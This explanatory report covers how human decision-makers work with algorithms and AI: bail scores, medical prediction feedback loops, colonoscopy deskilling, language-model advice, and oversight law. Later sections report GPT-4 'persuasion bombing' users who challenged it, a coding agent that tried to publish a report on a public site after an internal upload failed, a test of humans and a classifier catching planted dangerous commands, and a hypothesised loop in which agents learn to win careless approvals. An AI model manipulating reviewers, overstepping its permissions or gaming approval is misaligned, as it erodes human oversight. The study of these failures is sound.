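Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, while the Dane County judge imposed unnecessary cash bail less often than the formula would have. Both results can be right, partly because the studies made different comparisons. The Dane County study compared the judge with a formula that recommended cash bail more often than the judge required it. Angelova and colleagues removed that kind of difference by adjusting the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate.

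In a hypothetical court with 100 defendants, 20 have a high score, and 10 of them would offend if released. Another 20 have a medium score, and 6 of them would offend. The other 60 have a low score, and 6 of them would offend. The official formula detains the 40 people with medium or high scores. The judge detains only 20 people, but fewer of them would offend than of the 20 with high scores.

| Who decides | People detained | Harmless people detained | Offenders released | Total errors |
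|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official formula | 40 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Same scores with a higher cutoff | 20 | 10 | 12 | 22 |

The judge makes fewer errors than the official formula, so replacing the judge with it would make decisions worse. But the judge makes more errors than the higher cutoff, which uses the same scores and detains people at the same rate as the judge. Of the 80 people the judge releases, 17.5% offend, compared with 15% of those released under the higher cutoff. The Dane County comparison resembles the first and second rows, and tests whether a court should hand decisions to its existing formula. The mid-Atlantic comparison resembles the second and third rows, and tests whether a court's judges rank defendants better than the scores do.

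The two studies also covered very different numbers of judges, with only one in Dane County. If about one in ten judges can beat a good algorithm, that judge may have been one of them, and an average judge there might have done worse.

Decision-makers also differ in how much useful information they have that the algorithm lacks. A judge who decides from a written report before a five-minute hearing has little chance to learn anything extra. The hotline workers had heard a detailed allegation, and while the fault lasted they also had better data than the algorithm.

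A fairer test would compare the Dane County judge's decisions with decisions based on the PSA's scores, using a cutoff that requires cash bail as often as the judge did. But the judge required cash from some of the people who would get a signature bond under that cutoff, so we don't know how they would have behaved on one. Angelova and colleagues could estimate such outcomes by comparing dozens of judges who saw similar defendants, which isn't possible with only one judge.

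## How use of the algorithm changes later data and human skill

An algorithm's prediction can change how staff treat someone, which can change what happens to that person. The outcome then enters the records that analysts use to evaluate or retrain the algorithm. The people using the algorithm may also learn when it fails, get tired of it, or lose skills they no longer practise. Comparisons between judges and formulas usually leave out these changes because they treat the algorithm and its users as fixed.

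### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 40% risk of a dangerous complication for each of 100 patients. The model is right, because 40 of them would have the complication with ordinary care. But nurses give extra care to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%. This halves the risk, so only 20 patients have the complication. An analyst who compares the predictions with the records will think the model exaggerates risk.

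If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will predict 20% for such patients. That is below the nurses' threshold, so they will stop giving extra care and the 40 complications will return.

| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Extra care? | Complications in 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| Retrained once | 20% | No | 40 |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Yes | 20 |

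The nurses' response to each version's predictions keeps those predictions from coming true. The retrained model then estimates risk under whatever care patients actually got, although the nurses need to know the risk under ordinary care.

Recording who got extra care doesn't solve this if nurses help every patient above the threshold, because the new records then have the selective labels problem. The hospital could keep using its older records, but these become less relevant as patients and treatments change. It could also withhold the warning for a few randomly chosen patients, which is hard to justify if the extra care is known to work.

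Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result about calibration in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Suppose a model is calibrated on past records and a hospital uses it to decide which of two groups to treat. If the model is still calibrated afterwards, using it made no difference to outcomes, because for each group either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect.

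If a model is calibrated on both the old and the new records, each group's predicted risk equals both its old and its new event rate, so the event rate didn't change. In this setting, a hospital that kept only models that stayed perfectly calibrated would therefore reject any model that improved outcomes. With more than two groups, though, benefits to some patients could cancel out harm to others with the same predicted risk, and the model would still look calibrated.

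### When a poor prognosis confirms itself

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Doctors sometimes withhold a burdensome or scarce treatment from patients who seem likely to do badly even with it. If the treatment would have helped, these patients do worse without it, which makes the poor prognosis look correct.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it starts using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

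The invented numbers below assume 100 patients in each group and a treatment that helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 25 | 0.68 |

Fifteen more people die within six months, yet the AUC rises because the patients the model ranked lower now do even worse. A calibration check would detect the change, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 25% survived. But the hospital might conclude that the model had been too optimistic and retrain it to predict 25%, which would make withholding treatment seem even more reasonable.

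The formal result covers a simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group in which the predicted outcome is more likely. The mix of patients stays the same, and the outcome is never certain in either group.

Under these conditions, if treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, the AUC stays the same or rises, whatever its initial value. Using the model does harm if it takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a harmful one. The radiotherapy example meets both sets of conditions, so using the model does harm while its AUC rises.

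A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what the model predicts and what doctors did before.

| Predicted outcome and new policy | Previous policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Bad outcome, treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Good outcome, treat those likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
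| Good outcome, treat those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The nurses' extra care belongs in the first row. It brings high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. A hospital that dropped the model because its AUC had fallen would lose a tool that was working.

In simulations of treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. But the table doesn't apply to most real hospitals, where doctors were already treating some patients and not others. The researchers instead recommend randomly choosing which caregivers can use a model, then comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

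The Allegheny County and Colorado tools, which predict foster care placement, could have a similar problem. If a high score leads to an investigation, and the investigation leads to a placement that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the score will look accurate whether or not the child was in danger. The Colorado trial avoided this problem by measuring harm with hospital records.

### When models learn from decisions they influenced

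Sometimes the training data contains people's decisions but not the outcomes. For example, a company may train diagnostic software on doctors' diagnoses because finding out what each patient really had would cost too much. Once doctors use the software, their diagnoses partly reflect its advice, and the company trains the next version on those diagnoses.

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, analyse where this process leads. Let m be a model's accuracy and h(m) the accuracy of people who use it. If the next model reproduces their decisions perfectly, then

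accuracy of the next model = h(m).

If people fix more errors than they create, their performance with the model, h(m), is higher than the model's own performance, m, and the next model is better. The next model is worse if they create more errors than they fix. The process settles where h(m) = m, which Sühr and colleagues call a stable point.

Suppose two hospitals start with the same model, which is right 80% of the time. In hospital A, h(m) = 0.45 + 0.5m, and in hospital B, h(m) = 0.30 + 0.5m.

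| Version of the model | Accuracy in hospital A | Accuracy in hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 85% | 70% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 65% |
| 4 | 88.8% | 62.5% |
| Eventually | 90% | 60% |

If both hospitals test each new model against the diagnoses it learned from, they will see perfect agreement every time. To tell improvement from decline, they need to find out what some of the patients really had. Sühr and colleagues therefore suggest asking outside experts to confirm diagnoses, or following patients up, and training only on cases where the diagnosis is probably right.

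They also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. Participants chose which of 18 items to pack to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, but the problem is hard for people. The researchers analysed results from 1,289 of the 1,408 participants. Each person solved ten problems, either alone or with suggestions from one of six models that differed in performance.

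People working alone achieved 90.9% of the best possible value on average. With suggestions from the weakest model, which achieved 72% on its own, they achieved 89.4%. With the strongest model, which achieved 92% on its own, they achieved 92.6%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Sühr and colleagues conclude that performance would settle at about 92% after repeated retraining, even if the first model was much worse than people working alone.

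The stable point could have been higher, because people sometimes submitted their own solution even when the screen showed that the model's had a higher value. Paying people more for better solutions made no detectable difference in a separate test without the models.

This encouraging result is a projection. The researchers measured how people performed with six fixed models, then calculated the effect of retraining, assuming that each new model would perfectly match its users' performance. Participants could also see how valuable each solution was, whereas a doctor usually can't check a diagnosis so easily. A downward spiral may be more likely when people can't recognise the better answer.

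### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

People's behaviour can also change over months, as when judges in Virginia and Kentucky gradually used risk scores less. Doctors might learn from an AI by seeing what it flags, or they might stop practising the skill it supports and lose that skill, which is called deskilling.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark possible ones on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

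Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

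| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when working without it.

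The comparison can't rule out that other changes at the same time contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain part of the fall. The new patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, since the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

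The detection rate fell most in the centre where it was initially highest, dropping 12 percentage points from 39.7%. This could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the earlier rate without it, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Deskilling could explain this, but so could a busier clinic or patients with fewer adenomas.

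If deskilling is the explanation, trials that compare examinations with and without AI over the same period can overstate AI's benefit. In the Polish data, such a comparison would show AI raising the detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though both rates are below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues argue that this effect may have exaggerated AI's benefits in earlier trials.

### What later colonoscopy studies found

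*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A larger trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no sign of it. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

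| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After doctors stopped using AI, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

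The trial also tested the Norwegian doctors after they had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI. The less experienced doctors in the trial also had many months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. And because the trial didn't count smaller polyps, it could have missed a decline in how often doctors found them.

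A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation because its hospital had AI in only half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients over three years and found no decline in detection rates in examinations without AI. In those examinations, doctors with high initial detection rates continued to improve, while those with low rates showed no significant change. But doctors could have improved through ordinary practice over three years, so the study can't show how they would have done if the hospital had never introduced AI.

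*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about these results, notes that doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas than those using it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths. The patients examined without AI may also have been sicker in ways the matching didn't capture, especially since a cancer is usually easier to see than a small adenoma. If AI mainly helps doctors find tiny growths, a higher detection rate may no longer mean that patients are better protected from cancer.

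The largest recent study can't settle whether doctors lose skill by using AI. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, report that the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen US veterans' facilities after they got AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 control facilities. The control group shows what would probably have happened without AI, which the Polish study couldn't show. But according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the researchers didn't know which examinations used AI, so they couldn't measure doctors' performance without it. A quarter of the 124 doctors they surveyed worried about relying on AI too much.

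Together, these studies make lasting deskilling seem less likely than the Polish result alone did. They provide little evidence about whether doctors who use AI most days do worse on days when it is unavailable.

### Measuring the effects of repeated use

Answering that question requires separating several effects that most trials mix together. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They recommend measuring four effects. The invented figures below illustrate these effects for doctors in the twentieth week of a trial.

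| Doctor's experience with the AI | Accuracy in week 20 |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 70% |
| Gets it for the first time this week | 78% |
| Has had it every week | 74% |
| Had it every week until now, but not this week | 66% |

The immediate effect is the benefit of getting the AI for the first time, here 78 − 70 = 8 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference that earlier use makes to people who have the AI now, here 74 − 78 = −4 points. The global effect is the difference between constant use and no use, here 74 − 70 = 4 points, and always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. The skilling effect is the difference that earlier use makes after the AI is taken away, here 66 − 70 = −4 points, which would be deskilling.

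A one-session experiment would measure a benefit close to 8 points but not the later decline. A long trial comparing only constant use with no use would measure a benefit of 4 points, but it would not show that the benefit had once been larger or that doctors now did worse when the software was unavailable.

These distinctions suggest different remedies. If a tool does harm at first but helps after practice, people should practise on realistic cases before using it on real ones. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, they may need further training, or the tool could give advice only on the cases where it helps most. The measurements don't show why a benefit fades, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing users.

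### Why randomising each case can mislead

Many trials, including the one in Dane County, randomize case by case whether the person making the decision sees the algorithm's advice. If half the cases include advice, people see it only half as often as they would in ordinary use.

Suppose an algorithm is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. Constant use makes people follow its recommendation in 20 more cases out of 100, regardless of whether it is right. It will be right in 16 of these cases and wrong in 4. Without this habit, people would have done the opposite and been right in only 4, so the habit adds 12 correct decisions. If half as much exposure creates half as strong a habit, the trial will find only 6 of them. In general, it will understate the long-run benefit by

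(1 − p)(2a − 1)b,

where p is the share of cases with advice, a is the algorithm's accuracy, and b is the increase in agreement that constant use would cause. Here that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 points.

Wang and Baiocchi call this growing agreement automation bias, although in their model it improves decisions if the algorithm is right more than half the time. They also model alert fatigue, in which each mistake people see makes them less likely to follow later advice. With alert fatigue, a trial that randomises each case overstates how useful an algorithm with better than 50% accuracy would be in constant use. If people learn when to trust the advice, the trial understates the algorithm's benefit. All three models assume that earlier advice has no effect on decisions made without the algorithm. If it did, as the Polish study suggests, the comparison group would be affected too.

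In Dane County, earlier researchers tested whether seeing the recommendation in one hearing affected the judge's later decisions and found no evidence that it did. Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

They propose a stepped double wedge design. It randomly assigns some people to have the algorithm throughout the trial and others never to have it. The remaining groups either gain or lose the algorithm during the trial, each at a different time. In week 20, comparing people who have just lost the algorithm with people who have never had it gives the skilling effect. This comparison was not possible in the Polish or Norwegian study, because neither had a group of doctors who never used AI.

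The main drawback is that the design needs many decision-makers. In one set of simulations with growing agreement, it needed at least about 833 to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each case did. When the habit was twice as strong, about 175 were enough. A court with a handful of judges couldn't run such a trial. Even a large hospital might have to randomise whole departments, because doctors who discuss a tool can change how their colleagues use it.

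The design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If a hospital retrained its model halfway through, a fall in accuracy could come from the doctors' habits, the new model, or both.

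## Using systems that answer in text or act for the user

A judge receives a risk score in the same form every time, already calculated from facts that court staff have recorded. Someone who asks a language model for advice has to decide which facts to type in, interpret an answer that could take almost any form, and often choose among several suggestions. Accuracy can fall at each step, even if the model would do well with all the facts.

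Suppose people consult a model about their symptoms, and 70% of them mention the facts that matter. When they do, the model lists the right condition 90% of the time. When the right condition is on the list, 75% of people pick it. Ignoring lucky guesses, the share who end up with the right condition is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 47%.

The model would score 90% if it were given all the facts and graded on its list. Even a perfect model would raise the final figure only to about 53%, because the other two losses would remain.

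### Facts and suggestions lost in conversation

Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), which has since been revised, summarises the study. Participants worked on ten medical scenarios. They had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what the patient should do next, such as staying at home or going to hospital. Some participants used one of three language models, and the others were a control group.

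The models performed well on their own, but the people using them chose the right next step no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues found that participants and models gave each other incomplete information, and that participants had difficulty using the models' suggestions.

In an invented example, a man has chest pain, shortness of breath and a swollen calf after a long flight, which together suggest a blood clot in the lung. If he types only "chest pain, what could it be?", he leaves out the facts that help distinguish a clot from a pulled muscle. If the model then lists five possible causes, he has to rank them without medical training.

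Participants in the study made decisions about simulated patients. Real patients would have to notice the swollen calf themselves, which could make the losses larger. But they would also have more reason to be careful, and could answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover. The study is good evidence that the accuracy a model has on its own doesn't carry over to the people using it, but weaker evidence of how often real patients make mistakes.

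Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians reasoned about diagnoses with or without a language model. Access to the model didn't significantly improve their reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model again did well alone. Physicians should know which facts to mention, so poor questions probably don't fully explain the result.

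### When the system asks the questions

One possible remedy is for the system to choose what information to gather. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for one such system, MAI-DxO. It starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis.

Microsoft's AI diagnostic system identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

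No patients took part in the study. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, describes the simulation. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically. If a requested test result isn't in the file, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model then grades the final diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged only eight as potentially problematic, and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

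In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A standard language model suggested a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. But the gatekeeper always answers from the file, whereas a real patient might deny drinking hand sanitiser or be too confused to remember.

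The test provides strong evidence that a system can choose useful questions and interpret the answers. It removes the first loss in the earlier calculation because the system, rather than the user, chooses which facts to ask about, and it removes the last because it grades the system's own diagnosis. It can't show whether patients would answer accurately or whether doctors would act on a correct diagnosis.

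The complex cases also can't show how often the system would alarm healthy people, because every patient in them was ill. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people visiting a clinic have a serious disease. A system that finds 8 of them but wrongly diagnoses serious disease in 5% of the others would produce about 50 false alarms. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the false-alarm rate. They also compared the system with individual generalists, who in practice would refer many of these complex cases to specialists.

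Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the study will test the system's ability to judge how urgently people in emergency waiting rooms need care. The study should show whether the system can get the facts it needs from real patients. But researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones, so the study won't show whether physicians make better decisions with its help.

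### Editing a draft that is already good

People also use language models to draft work such as reports, which they then check and change. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested whether better models lead to better finished work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, with each task taking about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or no model. Experienced professionals graded the results on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 if their grade was 5 or higher.

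To compare people with models working alone, Merali used only tasks that involved analysis and writing, without outside software.

| Model | Model alone | Person with the model | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Strongest | 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 | 3.5 |

The models' grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, but the grades of people using those models didn't rise (p ≈ 0.85). People working with the weakest models did better than either the people or the models alone. Participants using the strongest models would have earned higher grades by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

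Merali concludes that people actively made the strongest models' work worse. The grades are consistent with that, but they don't show where the quality was lost. The researchers collected the models' solo answers separately, so these weren't the drafts participants saw. Participants may have edited good drafts badly, but they may also have asked for help with only part of the task, or left out some of the instructions, as people did in the medical study.

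Merali also suggests that people stopped once their work met a fixed standard. The bonus gave them no reason to aim higher than 5, but their average was below that. Fixed pay for each task also rewarded speed, and participants took about 8% less time for each year of progress in the models. They may have used better models to save time rather than to improve their work.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of work. In an earlier experiment, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali gave 300 professional translators a similar range of models. A tenfold increase in computing power raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations, possibly because translators can check each sentence against the original, while consultants have nothing comparable to check a strategy report against. In the Colorado benefits trial, where adjudicators also had to judge open-ended drafts,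 the model's help didn't clearly improve quality either.

### Challenging a model's answer

*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study of what happens when consultants ask a model to justify a draft they doubt. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 are probably those who tried to check the model's answers.

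When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically added statistics and arguments to support it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of openness, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and conclude that it undermines human oversight.

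The classification describes the model's text and doesn't by itself show that anyone gave in to it. A longer argument gives a model more chances to use different tactics, so the range of tactics would widen to some extent even if the challenges had no effect on its style. Stephen Downes adds that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have a correct answer. If the recommendation was reasonable, defending it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

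Researchers would need questions with known answers to learn whether challenging a model is a useful check. Suppose a model stands by 80% of its right answers when a user objects, and also by 80% of its wrong ones. Its persistence then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the user can't infer from it who is right, however convincing the reply sounds. If the model stood by 80% of its right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones, the ratio would be 4, and asking "are you sure?" would be worthwhile. If a model always or never gives way, the user learns nothing from objecting and has to check the figures outside the conversation.

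### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files, with little direction in between. To keep a person in control, many agents ask for permission before certain steps, and the user must judge each one before it happens.

Reviewing each request carefully is difficult when there are many. If an agent makes 200 approval requests in a day, a person who spends a minute on each needs more than three hours. Spending ten seconds on each takes about half an hour, but ten seconds may not be long enough to find out what is in a folder the agent would delete.

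The request may also leave out what the user needs to know. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company with its coding agent, Claude Code. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A user who glanced at that request might have mistaken it for the upload they had asked for.

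Users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task. People may look more closely at plans because they see them less often and because plans explain what the agent is trying to do. But they may also reject plans because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they are better at catching errors in plans.

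An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that reviewers are careless either. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. To measure how well people review, researchers need commands they know are dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study and did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The researchers gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, which Anthropic has since made the default replacement for most permission requests. Anthropic's published totals imply the following results.

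| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Adding the testers' review as a second check would have stopped only six more commands, or about 5% of those the classifier missed.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests. This fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who approved quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

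The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own files, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also used these results to support a change to its own product. The share of dangerous commands blocked doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe ones. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for moderately more careful users to close.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users weren't randomly assigned to either mode, so they may have been doing different kinds of work, and the harm was graded by a model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

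### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents are hard for their users to oversee. A user must pursue their own goal while following the agent's plan, judging each action and foreseeing its consequences. The record of what the agent did is long, technical and spread across several components. Tired users then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed a few automatic tests, or that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes. The paper argues that repeated shallow review also weakens the expertise and critical thinking that good review requires.

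Their paper is a position paper based on earlier research, with no experiment of its own. Their evidence for shortcuts includes observations of experienced developers supervising coding agents. Their evidence for lasting harm to people's abilities comes more from research into other kinds of automation, users' accounts of their own experience, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this directly measures whether supervising agents makes someone a worse supervisor months later. The evidence on whether doctors lose skills is also mixed.

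Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is under way. This is a good reason to expect that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. Some have already adapted by avoiding requests for permission. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about certain kinds of command.

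Mitchell and colleagues also worry that careless approvals could affect how developers train later agents. Suppose an agent's detailed plans are right 80% of the time, and users approve 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 78%. Its short, confident summaries are right only 70% of the time, but they are easy to skim, so users approve 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, for an overall rate of 93.5%. A developer who trains the agent to win approval will favour the summaries, even though they are wrong more often and make errors harder to spot.

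This resembles the earlier problem of diagnostic software learning from diagnoses it had influenced, except that here the agent can also learn to make its reviewers less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't report a case of it. A developer could look for it by having independent experts check samples of approved actions, to see whether approval rates rise over time while the share of correct actions stays the same or falls.

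## What laws on human oversight require

Someone who approves an AI agent's command after a two-second glance is still a human in the loop, but whether that approval satisfies the law depends on the place and the type of decision. Some laws restrict decisions made without real human involvement, while others require a person to be involved and specify what that person must be able to do.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that software makes alone, and the UK has its own version. The EU's AI Act covers systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education and public services. California's SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal at work. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

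| Law | What triggers the duty | What the person must be able to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Intervene when the affected person asks | The organisation must be able to show that it complied, but the law prescribes no record of the review |
| UK data protection law | A significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" | Intervene when the affected person asks | As under the GDPR |
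| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk AI system | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | The system's automatic logs, for at least six months |
| California's SB 947 | An employer relies "primarily" on an automated output to discipline or dismiss an employee | Corroborate the output or reject it | A written notice to the employee, but no explicit duty to keep records |

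### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR allows solely automated decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

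Because of the word "solely", an organisation could seemingly avoid the rules just by having an employee sign every automated decision. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation" in 2019 and warned that rules for automated decisions don't apply when people rubber-stamp them.

A ruling on credit scores has made this way out less secure. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) describes a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

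If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, she might never have learned how her score was produced, because SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it and the lender didn't have the details. The Court closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes one of the Court's reasons, that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

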